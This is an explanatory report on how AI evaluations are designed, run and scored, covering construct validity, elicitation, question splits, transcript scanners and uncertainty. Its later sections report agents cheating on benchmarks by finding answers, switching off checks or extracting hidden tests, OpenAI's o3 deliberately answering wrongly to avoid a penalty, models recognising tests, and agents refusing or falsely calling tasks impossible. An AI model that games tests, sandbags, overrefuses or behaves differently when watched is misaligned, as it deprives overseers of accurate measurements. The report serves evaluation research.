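People checked a tenth of the runs and disagreed with the LLM judge on 6% to 7% of the points about correctness and 18% of those about safety. This was less disagreement than in the third exercise, though the tasks and the judge had also changed. The two institutes used the same scenarios but built their test software independently. The best agent was fully safe in 57% of Singapore's runs but 35% of Korea's. Singapore AISI attributes the gap to differences in the set-up and in the software around the model.

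*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reported the full results in June, after the institutes had refined the test. Despite the more realistic tools, some agents still behaved as if they knew they were in a simulation. The separate scores also showed that, in one of Singapore's scenarios, two agents did the job completely correctly in every run but never handled the data fully safely, a problem that a single pass rate would have hidden.

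## Deciding what a test is meant to measure

When Singapore and Korea scored correctness and safety separately, they found agents that did a job perfectly and still mishandled the data. To do this, they first had to decide what each score should measure. A construct is the ability or tendency that evaluators want to measure. They can't observe it directly, so they infer it from what a model does on particular tasks.

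### From a broad concept to a score

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) describes measurement as a process with four levels, adapted from political science. An evaluator starts with a broad concept, which includes everything people might mean by a term, and narrows it to an explicit definition. The evaluator then turns the definition into tasks and a scoring rule, which produce a score. The table follows "cyber capability" through an invented test and adds the claim someone might base on the score.

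| Level | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Broad concept | "Cyber capability" | People use the term for different abilities |
| Definition | Breaking into a company's server alone, through publicly known flaws | It omits something important, such as tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Tasks and scoring rule | 40 practice servers, each with a hidden file to find | All the servers have the same kind of flaw |
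| Score | 60% | The average hides that the model solved every easy task and no hard ones |
| Claim | "This model could break into a hospital's network" | The hospital has staff who watch for intruders, and the practice servers had none |

In the Network's agent test, Model E did far better on one set of hacking puzzles than on the other. Both scores may be accurate, but neither measures the model's overall "cyber capability".

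Wallach and colleagues complain that machine learning researchers often go straight from the broad concept to the tasks. For example, two well-known benchmarks for stereotyping were built with only a general definition of a stereotype. The paid workers who helped build them had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype, and may have disagreed with each other.

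A written definition also lets more people take part. A specialist in infectious diseases may be unable to read the test software but can still say that the definition leaves out the hardest part of making a weapon.

### Construct validity and external validity

Construct validity is the degree to which an evaluation measures what it claims to measure. External validity is the degree to which its results hold outside the test. A set of clearly written arithmetic problems may measure arithmetic well, but the result may not hold for questions from customers who misspell words and leave out numbers.

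Researchers check construct validity by collecting several kinds of evidence, because nobody knows the true amount of "reasoning" in a model to compare the score with. The table is based mainly on the list in *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025).

| Kind of evidence | What an evaluator checks |
|---|---|
| Content | Whether the tasks cover all the important parts of the construct |
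| Structural | Whether the scoring reflects how those parts fit together |
| Convergent | Whether models get similar results on other tests of the same construct |
| Discriminant | Whether the test can tell the construct apart from others |
| Predictive | Whether the scores forecast something that happens later, outside the test |
| External | Whether the result holds with other users, wording, tools and settings |

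Researchers group these kinds of evidence differently, though the grouping matters less than having the evidence. Some treat prediction as part of construct validity, while Salaudeen and colleagues list it separately.

The members of the Network (now called NAAIMES for short) use both terms in their first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). They also point out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity.

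### A biology test and a would-be attacker

Suppose an institute gives a model 500 multiple-choice questions on biology, some about dangerous microbes. The model answers 80% correctly, and a minister concludes that it could help someone make a biological weapon.

Salaudeen and colleagues would ask how far this claim is from what the institute measured. In their example, a model solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its success is reasonable evidence that it can also solve textbook problems in linear algebra, but much weaker evidence that it reasons like a human expert. Similarly, the biology score is good evidence that the model would do well on another 500 questions of the same kind, but the minister's claim needs much more support.

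The first weakness is the test's content. A multiple-choice test shows whether a model recognises the right answer among four, but an attacker would need it to answer open questions. The attacker might also need to carry out laboratory work, notice mistakes and obtain materials. If the questions cover only textbook facts, the test leaves out most of what could stop the attacker.

The score may also measure something else. A model with broad general knowledge could do well on all sorts of science questions, so the institute should compare the results with those from another subject, such as astronomy. If the models come out in the same order on both tests, the biology score is weak evidence of knowledge specific to biology. The institute could also ask the same questions without answer options. A model whose score then drops from 80% to 40% may have been good at eliminating wrong options.

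The institute also cannot assume that the test means the same for a model as for a student. Wallach and colleagues warn against simply giving AI systems tests designed for people. A student who passes a biology exam has usually spent time in a laboratory, so passing suggests some practical skill, but a model can pass without that skill.

A human uplift study would come closer to answering the minister's question, but it also needs a good measure of success. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that AI can raise scores through fluent or wordy writing without making people better at the task. If the researchers graded only written plans, the group with the model might score higher because of its writing style.

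A low score on the multiple-choice test is better evidence of safety than a high score is of danger, provided the model answered as well as it could. If a version of the model without safeguards scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, it would be unlikely to give an attacker much expert advice.

### What researchers found in existing benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well benchmark creators deal with these problems. They began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model then screened out articles that did not fit, leaving 522. Finally, 29 experts read the remaining articles and kept 445.

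The experts used a fixed list of questions about what each benchmark measured, how its creators chose and scored the tasks, and what they claimed. Two experts separately reviewed a random sample of 46 articles. Their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so the percentages below depend partly on who read which article.

| What the creators of the benchmark did | Share of the 445 |
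|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Less than 10% |
| Chose all their tasks because the data was easy to get | 12.3% |
| Scored at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |

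Among the benchmarks with a definition, 47.8% defined something that has no agreed meaning, such as "harmlessness", so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept.

Reused questions can cause less obvious problems. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its questions use numbers chosen to be easy to work with by hand, so a good score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

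The review stops at 2024 and does not cover benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at one of these conferences. It examines what benchmark creators wrote, so a benchmark could be valid even if its creators never defended its validity. The review still influenced the Network, whose members' guidance repeats several items from Bean and colleagues' checklist almost word for word, including the advice to define the construct precisely and justify the choice of tasks and metrics. UK AISI was one of the institutions behind the review.

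In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by what they are meant to measure and checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models in a similar order.

Benchmarks of capabilities such as knowledge and reasoning mostly ranked the models similarly to other benchmarks in the same group, but they agreed just as well with benchmarks in other capability groups. They may therefore measure much the same thing under different names. Safety benchmarks for bias, or for refusing harmful requests, often ranked the models in quite different orders even within one group. An institute comparing the safety of two models could therefore get a different answer by choosing another benchmark with the same label.

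The researchers also looked at individual answers. They used a standard model from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the ability θ of the AI model and the difficulty *b* of the question:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*))

For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers compared two versions of their statistical model. One gave each AI model a single ability, θ, for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate θ for each. If the benchmarks measure the same thing, separate abilities should hardly improve the predictions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, separate abilities added an average of only 0.012 for pairs of capability benchmarks in the same group, but 0.032 for pairs of safety benchmarks in the same group. They added 0.062 when one benchmark measured refusal and the other measured excessive refusal, two constructs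 that researchers had deliberately separated.

In an analysis of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared construct, meaning the ability or behavior the benchmarks were meant to measure. A multiple-choice biology test may therefore produce model rankings closer to those from other multiple-choice tests than to those from an open-ended test of the same knowledge.

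Accuracy scores on BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, agreed more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to know. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and its accuracy score would be the same either way.

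Desai and colleagues do not treat weak agreement as proof that a benchmark is bad, because a construct like bias may have several unrelated parts. They did not remove the effect of general ability, which could explain why the capability benchmarks agree so well. But both possibilities are reasons to distrust a single score for "safety" or "reasoning".

### Definitions or predictions

Wallach and colleagues think AI researchers should learn from social scientists, who have spent more than fifty years measuring abstract and disputed things such as democracy and ideology. Salaudeen and colleagues draw on psychological testing to make a similar case, but they start from the claim a test is used to support rather than the concept it is meant to measure. In their view, a test can be valid for some claims and not others, so one that fails as a measure of reasoning may still support a narrower claim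 about school mathematics.

Salaudeen and colleagues' approach usually suits the institutes better. The Network's guidance is for evaluators who use existing tests, and they cannot build a new one for every question a minister asks. Wallach and colleagues' method is more useful when an institute designs its own tests.

An objection to both is that governments need to know what will happen, and a good prediction may not need a well-defined concept. If a score accurately predicts how often a bank's AI help desk will issue wrong refunds, the bank can use it without defining "reliability". *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, calls predicting outside criteria the kind of validity that people in the field know best. Salaudeen and colleagues also accept that methods that improve scores on several benchmarks tend to help on new tasks.

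The objection is convincing for common, visible outcomes like refunds. The bank can compare last month's scores with last month's errors and drop a test that predicts badly. Governments cannot do this for a biological attack or an AI system that escapes human control, because they have few or no cases to compare. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) leaves out the comparison with a validated standard because none exists. For rare disasters, an evaluator has to rely more on a clear definition and an argument about how the measured ability could cause harm.

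Even the bank must decide what makes a refund wrong before it can count errors. If it changes the model or the refund rules, the score may no longer predict errors as it did before. Having some idea of why the score predicted them would help the bank judge whether to trust it again.

### Whether to start from a risk model

An argument of this kind is what the Network's members call a risk model, and they left open whether every evaluation should have one. In the biology example, a simple risk model might divide an attack into theoretical planning and laboratory work. If *p*₁ is the chance that an attacker manages the planning and *p*₂ the chance of then managing the laboratory work, the chance of doing both is

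P(success) = *p*₁ × *p*₂

Suppose, using invented figures, that an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at the planning and a 1% chance of succeeding at the laboratory work, which gives a 0.5% chance overall. An AI model that makes the planning certain to succeed raises the overall chance to 1%. A model that doesn't help with the planning but raises the chance of success in the laboratory to 10% raises the overall chance to 5%. The first model would score as more dangerous on the multiple-choice test, although the second adds nine times as much to the attacker's overall chance. With a risk model, the institute could see that it should test for help in the laboratory.

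A risk model can also be wrong. If it leaves out a way of causing harm, every test based on it will have the same gap. Its figures are usually guesses, and for weapons, the people best able to improve those guesses may work with secret information. An evaluator who relies only on risk models might also miss abilities that nobody has yet connected with harm.

Evaluators should have a risk model when they want to make a claim about harm. An institute that only compares how well two models summarise Korean news doesn't need one. The Network's guidance comes close to this position. When a benchmark measures the objective only indirectly, the members advise evaluators to support the connection with threat models, real uses and expert knowledge.

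### Testing a whole system

A test score is least informative about real use when an evaluator tests a model alone but people will use it inside a product. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) shows how the same fault takes different forms in a model, a chatbot and an agent. A model that makes things up may invent a historical fact. In a customer service chatbot it may invent a refund policy, and an agent may pay out the wrong refund.

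The Singaporean institute wants evaluators to use the system as its users do, with the same tools, filters and memory of earlier conversations, while keeping the test away from live data. The tasks should also match the job, so software that writes medical notes should be tested on summarizing conversations between doctors and patients instead of answering multiple-choice questions about medicine.

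The right measure depends on how much freedom an agent has. If a bank requires its agent to confirm a customer's identity before opening an account record, the evaluator should check the order of the steps. If the agent may update a file by any method, checking the order would penalise a good solution, so it is better to check whether the final file is correct.

Singapore AISI also suggests two ways to decide what result is good enough. Evaluators can list failures they will not accept, however well the system does otherwise. For other failures, they can compare the system with its previous version, with people doing the same work or with similar products. This gives an operator a usable threshold, although a new system would pass the comparison if it were only slightly better than a bad old one.

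Testers of real products already work much like this. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* (2025) describes a pilot in which 17 organisations that used generative AI worked with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants most often used test data made for each application. They rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check for harmful content in applications open to the public.

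When organizations design their own tests, the results become hard to compare. A hospital in Singapore and a bank in Canada may each learn what they need, but another institute can do little with the two scores. Singapore AISI acknowledges this and wants shared reporting standards. Standard benchmarks remain useful for comparing the underlying models, but they can't replace a test of the finished product.

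### What to test first

Building tests for one system takes more resources than downloading a benchmark, and smaller institutes cannot do everything. The French institute, INESIA, addressed this problem in a post for the Seoul meeting in July 2026. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, INESIA advises that evaluators should first establish what decision their work will inform, who will make it, and which results would change the next step. They should then start with light tests, run deeper ones only where the light tests give a reason to, and state the limits of their work.

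The most useful part of this advice is to ask which results would change the next step, because the answer can show that a test is unnecessary. If a ministry would commission an uplift study regardless of the biology score, the institute can skip the cheap multiple-choice test. The test is worth running first if the ministry would pay for the study only when the score is above 60%.

But if a light first test misses a danger, nobody will run the deeper tests that might find it. An institute should therefore choose a screening test that is more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a danger, and take a closer look at a few of the models that pass.

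The Network's guidance adds practical considerations, such as the staff and computing a test needs and whether others have published results on the same benchmark. It refers readers to an article by Mougan and colleagues in *Science* (2026) for more on setting priorities with few resources. It also warns that evaluators who automate their scoring may drift towards constructs that software can score easily. A small budget makes this more likely. Multiple-choice biology questions cost less to mark than tests of how well a model helps with laboratory work, so an institute that always picks the cheaper test will keep measuring the less important ability.

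### Saturation and contamination

Even a well-chosen benchmark becomes less useful once it is saturated. Desai and colleagues dropped four of their 56 benchmarks in 2026 because the best model scored less than 0.05 above the median model on their scale. A saturated benchmark can still show that a model has reached a certain level, but not which of two strong models is better or how far they exceed that level.

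Contamination means that a model's training data included the test questions or very similar material. A high score may then reflect memory instead of the ability the test is meant to measure. This can happen without cheating, because developers collect huge amounts of text from the internet, including popular benchmarks. Developers can also contaminate a benchmark in a broader sense by choosing, over several years, the training methods that happen to raise its scores.

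GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems from the Network's pilot, was probably saturated by 2024 and seems to be contaminated too. Bean and colleagues report that models do significantly worse on new problems of the same kind, and they think contamination is the likely reason. They still consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics problems, but they are more careful about treating it as a measure of logical reasoning.

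Evaluators can reduce contamination by keeping some questions secret or by generating new ones for each test. Bean and colleagues also recommend putting an unusual string of characters in the published files so that developers can search for it and keep the benchmark out of their training data. This works only if developers look for the string and people who repost the questions on other websites include it. Secret questions are safer, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes or judge whether they represent the construct.

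## Running a test so that its result can be compared

Two institutes can use the same benchmark and still report different scores, as the American and Singaporean teams did with GSM8K in 2024. The score also depends on many small decisions about prompts, settings and marking. The Network's members gave advice on these decisions in their first guidance document, *Best Practice*, published in July 2026 under the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

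### Who the guidance is for

The members wrote for third-party evaluators, who are neither a model's developer nor its customer. They expected new testers to begin with automated tests, so they covered only those, and only ones that someone else had already built. They did not cover how to test agents or interpret results, though they think many of the same practices suit agents.

Much of the advice comes from NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks CAISI released in January 2026. According to CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is for technical staff at any organisation that evaluates AI, including developers and companies that use AI. CAISI called the practices preliminary and invited comments until the end of March. The Network's members refer readers to the draft for details at most steps and add further advice on elicitation.

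The American draft has three parts, on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's document covers only the first two, so it helps evaluators produce a score carefully but gives them little help in deciding what conclusions the score supports. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, CAISI advises evaluators to report their uncertainty and to avoid claims that go beyond the benchmark's scope.

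### The protocol, and what has to stay the same

An evaluator first designs a protocol that sets out which questions to use, how to word the prompts, how to query the model and how to score its answers. Following CAISI, the members name three aims: comparable results, test conditions that resemble real use, and controlled costs. These aims can conflict. For example, a prompt that imitates a hurried customer makes a test more realistic, but the scores are harder to compare with those from institutes that used a tidier prompt.

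The members want every model in a comparison to be scored the same way. In the earlier example of 200 arithmetic problems, an LLM judge gave a model 75%, while a word search gave the same answers 69%. If an institute used the judge for one model and the word search for another, it could find a six-point gap between two models that had answered equally well.

Prompts are different because they affect the answers themselves. Suppose an evaluator tells two models to reply with a single number. One model works through the problem in a hidden scratchpad before it replies. The other can reason only in the text it writes, so the instruction keeps it from reasoning. Both models received the same prompt, but the second model's score is poor evidence of what it can do.

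An institute that wants to know what each model can do at its best may write a different prompt for each. If a bank wants to know which model works best with its existing instructions, the institute should use the same prompt for every model.

Separate prompts can also be unfair. If a tester spends a week on one model's prompt and an afternoon on the other's, the results will partly reflect the difference in effort. The members ask evaluators to record which settings they tried and why they chose the final ones, so readers can at least see such an imbalance, but they do not ask for equal effort. An evaluator could decide in advance how many prompts to try for each model. This would fit with pre-registration, which the members call best practice in their glossary. They suggest that testers approve even a draft of the report before they set up the model.

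### Bringing out what a model can do

Adjusting prompts and settings in this way is part of capability elicitation, which aims to bring a model's performance to the level the evaluator wants to measure. The techniques in UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* include prompting the model to plan, giving it tools such as a command line, and choosing the best of several answers. Testers can also have several copies of a model criticise one another's work.

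UK AISI mentions research in which these techniques improved performance about as much as training a model with five to twenty times more computing power would. A tester who uses only a basic prompt could therefore mistake a strong model for a much weaker one.

How hard an evaluator should try to get the best performance from a model depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If a ministry asks whether well-equipped criminals could use the model for a cyberattack, the evaluator should try hard, because the criminals would. If a bank asks how well the model will work at its help desk on an ordinary day, the evaluator should use ordinary prompts and check that nothing in the test limits the model's performance.

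UK AISI's researchers begin with a baseline so that they can tell how much of a score came from elicitation. They report the techniques that failed as well as those that worked. They admit that current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks, so two skilled teams may reach different maximum scores for the same model, and neither can prove that it has found the model's best performance.

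### Why evaluators should hold some questions back

Elicitation can also make a model look better than it is. If an evaluator keeps adjusting a prompt to suit certain questions, the model will score higher on those questions than on new ones. The members call this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and they recommend dividing the questions into three separate sets.

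| Set | Use | Suggested size | Example with 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Trying things by hand and reading the answers | 2 to 5 questions | 4 |
| Tuning | Choosing prompts and settings | 70–80% | 146 |
| Evaluation | Producing the reported score | 20–30% | 50 |

To see why this matters, suppose that a model can solve 60% of questions of a certain kind, and that an evaluator tries ten prompts on all 200 questions. The prompts are in fact equally good, but chance will push each score a little above or below 60%. The standard deviation, which measures the typical size of this error, is

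√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points.

The highest of ten such scores is, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations (5.3 points) above the true rate. The evaluator would pick the prompt that scored highest by chance and report about 65%. With 50 prompts, the highest score would average nearly 8 points above the true rate.

This calculation assumes that the prompts' scores vary independently. In practice, the model gets the same hard questions wrong with most prompts, so the scores are correlated and the excess is smaller. But evaluators also read the wrong answers and rewrite the prompt to fix them. If the model got three questions wrong because it didn't convert minutes into hours, adding a reminder to the prompt would raise the score on this benchmark more than on other questions.

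With the split, the evaluator chooses the prompt that scores best on the 146 tuning questions, where it may score 66%, and then runs it on the 50 unused questions, where it will average 60% again. If one prompt really is better than the others, most of its advantage will remain on the unused questions.

The disadvantage is a less precise score. Chance can easily move a result on 50 questions by 14 points in either direction, compared with 7 points on 200. The members therefore treat the percentages as a starting point. An evaluator with 10,000 questions could tune on a few hundred and keep the rest for the final score. An evaluator who uses a fixed prompt and tunes nothing can report a score on all the questions.

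The members advise evaluators to make and document their own split when a benchmark does not come with one. This protects each score from tuning, but it makes scores from different institutes harder to compare. If two institutes each picked 50 of the 200 questions at random, they would share only about 12 or 13. For a joint test, they would need to agree on the split as well as the benchmark.

A split also does not help if the model saw all 200 questions during training. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST has started testing models on data it hides from them beforehand. The programme will begin with models that process both images and text.

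### The settings to record

Some settings can change a score as much as switching to a better model would. The table lists the main ones and how each can affect the result.

| Setting | How it can move a score |
|---|---|
| Prompt and worked examples | They affect how the model understands the question and whether it reasons before answering |
| Temperature and similar controls | They change how random the answers are |
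| Reasoning effort | More effort usually raises the score and the cost, especially in advanced mathematics |
| Limit on length | A low limit can stop the model before it reaches an answer |
| Number of attempts, and how to combine them | One success in five is worth 0.2 on average, 1 if a single success is enough, and 0 if the majority counts |
| Provider | Another company may run the same model with less memory or lower precision |
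| Safeguards | A refusal usually counts as a wrong answer |
| Tools and internet access | Tools can make a task easier, and the answers may be online |
| Scoring rule or judge | Different rules can give the same answers different marks |
| Versions of the model and the test code | Either may change while the name stays the same |

Setting the temperature to zero should make a model choose its most likely words each time, but its answers to the same question can still vary. One reason is that providers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly affect the calculation. An evaluator who runs each question once at temperature zero will not see this variation.

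A full record does not make two scores comparable. If one institute tests a model at high reasoning effort and another at low effort, readers can use the record to explain a gap between the scores, but not to work out how large the gap would have been at the same effort. One institute has to rerun the test at the other's effort level to find that out.

### From the code to the full run

When the protocol is ready, the evaluator writes the code. The members recommend building it from separate parts, so that a tester can replace the judge without changing the questions. They also recommend using existing software such as Inspect or Moonshot. They suggest version numbers with three parts. The first changes when the evaluator redesigns the test, the second when they make smaller additions, and the third when they fix a bug.

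Under that last rule, a tester who repairs a word search so that it accepts "half an hour" as well as "30 minutes" changes only the third number of the version, but the repair could raise the score in the arithmetic example by six points. Readers should not assume that results from versions 1.0.0 and 1.0.1 are comparable.

Evaluators next do trial runs on a few questions to check whether the software saves the logs and recognises the answers. They then alternate between small and larger runs until the test works properly, and only then do the full run. They should keep all the model's inputs and outputs and the judge's logs, and label each log as a debugging, tuning or final run. Otherwise someone might mistake a tuning score for the reported result.

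Debugging continues throughout the test. When evaluators find a fault, they should record it and any changes they make, and decide whether to repeat the affected questions. An average score rarely shows where the faults are, so the members advise evaluators to read transcripts, especially those with failed runs or strange answers.

### What transcripts reveal

Large tests produce more transcripts than anyone can read. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) explain how to examine them with scanners, which are programs or language models that search for a particular behaviour. The group included staff from UK AISI, CAISI and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. They advise researchers to decide on a purpose, organise the logs, read some by hand and narrow the question, and then to build a scanner, check it against human judgement and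 use the results.

In their example, models did unexpectedly badly on hacking tasks. The researchers read some transcripts and found agents that refused important steps as too dangerous or stopped halfway through. Searching for words such as "sorry" found only some of these cases, because models refuse in many different ways. A language model with detailed instructions was much better at finding them. The low scores therefore probably reflected refusals as well as a lack of skill.

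The scanner's labels matched the human labels on 99% of 400 samples. The researchers then rewrote one of the scanner's definitions to cover agents that falsely called a task impossible, and compared the scanner with the same human labels again. This second comparison therefore did not test the scanner on unseen material, a mistake that the three-way split prevents.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking a scanner on transcripts not used to improve it. The paper examines τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent acts as an airline's customer service worker and has to follow company policy. An agent's score was the share of tasks it completed in all five attempts.

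The researchers used LLM judges and manual checks to find faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In some, the reference answer contradicted the policy the agent had to follow. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average score of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the agents had averaged only about 1.6% on the faulty ones. The researchers developed their search from tasks that nearly every agent had failed, so they may have missed faults that made other tasks too easy.

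The transcripts also showed differences that did not appear in the scores. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but simulated customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break company policy about four times as often. An airline would want to know this before it let either model issue refunds.

The Network's members tell evaluators to check scanners against human labels, but they don't say how many transcripts the check requires. Dubois and colleagues list this question among the field's open problems, along with how much a scanner's results vary when it is run twice on the same transcript.

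### Models that exploit faults in a test

Some models get points by exploiting a fault in the test. CAISI searched its old transcripts for such cases and published the results through NIST in late 2025. It distinguishes two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, a model finds information that gives away the answer. In grader gaming, it satisfies the scoring rule without doing the task as intended.

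| Benchmark | Task | How some agents cheated | Runs that succeeded by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Hacking puzzles | Looked for answers online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | Switched off checks | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Exploiting known security flaws | Crashed the server instead | 4.8% |

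These figures are lower limits, since CAISI could count only the cheating it found. The rates may have risen since then, because researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic found that more capable models generally cheated more. They gave models impossible versions of common benchmarks, and some leading models cheated in most cases. NIST describes their experiment and another by the testing company Scale AI, in which models did about 15% worse after the testers blocked a website that hosts many benchmarks.

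Cheating also makes comparisons unfair. If two models are equally skilled and only one looks up the answers, the other gets a lower score.

CAISI counts a solution as cheating if it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it, even if the model broke no explicit rule and did not understand that it was doing something wrong. This definition suits a capability test, because an answer found on a website is not evidence of hacking skill, whatever the instructions said. In a propensity test, it would matter a great deal whether the model had received a rule and ignored it.

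Network members advise evaluators to switch off internet access unless the test needs it, isolate the test environment, and scan transcripts for cheating. CAISI also recommends clear rules in the prompt and a shared list of what agents may do in each benchmark. These measures can stop known tricks, but Kirgis and colleagues doubt that even careful designers can foresee every new one. The guidance also does not explain how to score a run in which the evaluator finds cheating.

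### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

That omission can change a result greatly. In June 2026, METR tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of three new OpenAI models. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time people would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing, not how long the model can keep working.

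METR (2026) reports that it detected a higher rate of cheating by the model than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task the model revealed information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
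|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, so the model gets credit only for tasks it seems to have solved as intended. This can underestimate a model that cheated on a task it could have solved honestly. Even so, the result is not a firm lower limit, because METR may have missed some cheating and counted it as success.

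Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated removed all the data for several of the long tasks that were most useful for the estimate. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success credits the model with tasks it may be unable to do, and puts the estimate far beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that how an agent succeeded matters, even if a user only cares whether the job gets done, because a benchmark should predict what the agent will do elsewhere. A programmer who asks for new software has no hidden answer for the model to find, so a success that depended on finding one is weak evidence of what the model would do for that programmer.

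The lowest figure is therefore the best one to compare with METR's earlier results. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts this figure at about the level of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below that of its Claude Mythos. But METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measure. It judged from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that the model's software and research skills were not far beyond those of the best existing models. OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores, so this conclusion rests partly on the developer's own evidence.

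METR published all three figures, which is more useful than publishing only one. If one institute had counted cheating as failure and another had excluded it, they could have reported 11 and 71 hours from the same transcripts. The Network's members could prevent this in a joint test by agreeing beforehand on how to score cheating. Repairing the tasks and running them again would be better still, since no scoring rule can show what the model would have done without the fault. METR also thinks that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can influence how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might reduce cheating.

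### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Small clues can reveal a test. Dubois and colleagues mention AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, whose error messages contained a folder name that included the word "benchmark". Researchers discovered this only later.

Models can also do badly on purpose. Kirgis and colleagues cite a transcript in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because scoring too well would bring a penalty. A tester who saw only the answers would think the model lacked the knowledge.

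The members advise evaluators to report evaluation awareness when a model expresses it and to discuss how it could affect the result. Evaluators can also remove obvious clues that the model is being tested. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and the members say researchers do not yet know how to measure unspoken awareness. A transcript with no mention of a test therefore does not prove that the model behaved as it would in ordinary use.

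OpenAI gave METR the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, where METR saw the model thinking about the test environment. An evaluator who saw only the final answers might have missed this. METR worries that a future model could appear to misbehave less because it has learned to avoid detection.

A model that recognises a capability test cannot easily show a skill it does not have, so the main danger is a score that understates its ability. Evaluation awareness is a bigger problem in propensity tests, where a model may behave well only because it suspects that someone is watching. The Network's guidance does not cover propensity tests.

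### When the provider runs a weaker version

An evaluator may also test a worse version of a model without knowing it. Providers can save memory by storing the numbers inside a model less precisely, which is called quantisation, but this can weaken the model. Software errors can also weaken it, as can using the wrong chat template, the format that separates the user's messages from the model's. The risk is greatest when evaluators run a model themselves, but commercial providers can also change how they run one.

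The members recommend comparing results on the exploratory questions with scores that the developer or others have published, and investigating large differences. This would catch a model that produces nonsense, but two to five questions are too few to reveal a smaller drop in performance. Suppose a developer reports 80% and the provider's version scores only 60%. The weaker version would still get at least four out of five questions right about a third of the time. The 146-question tuning set would be much better for this check, because a 20-point drop would be hard to miss.

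A difference from the published score may also have another cause, such as a different prompt or more reasoning effort. With an open-weight model, the evaluator can compare providers by sending the same questions to a second one with the same settings. If only the developer runs the model, the evaluator has to ask the developer whether anything has changed.

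## How certain a score is and how far automated judges can be trusted

A score would vary even if nobody made a mistake, because a test includes only some of the possible tasks and a model answers partly at random. The settings and the marking add uncertainty too, and each source of uncertainty needs a different remedy.

| Source of uncertainty | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Another 156 tasks might have been easier | More tasks |
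| Chance in the answers | The model solves a task once and fails it the next time | More attempts at each task |
| Settings | Another prompt would have suited the model better | Tests with several prompts and settings |
| Marking | The judge passes answers that people would fail | Comparison with human marks |

### The standard error of a pass rate

In the Network's test of AI agents, Model A passed an average of about 46% of its tasks. Suppose it passed that share of the 156 tasks in one language. The standard error is the typical distance between such a score and the average the model would get over many tests of the same kind. For a pass rate *p* on *n* tasks, it is

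√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.46 × 0.54 / 156) ≈ 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

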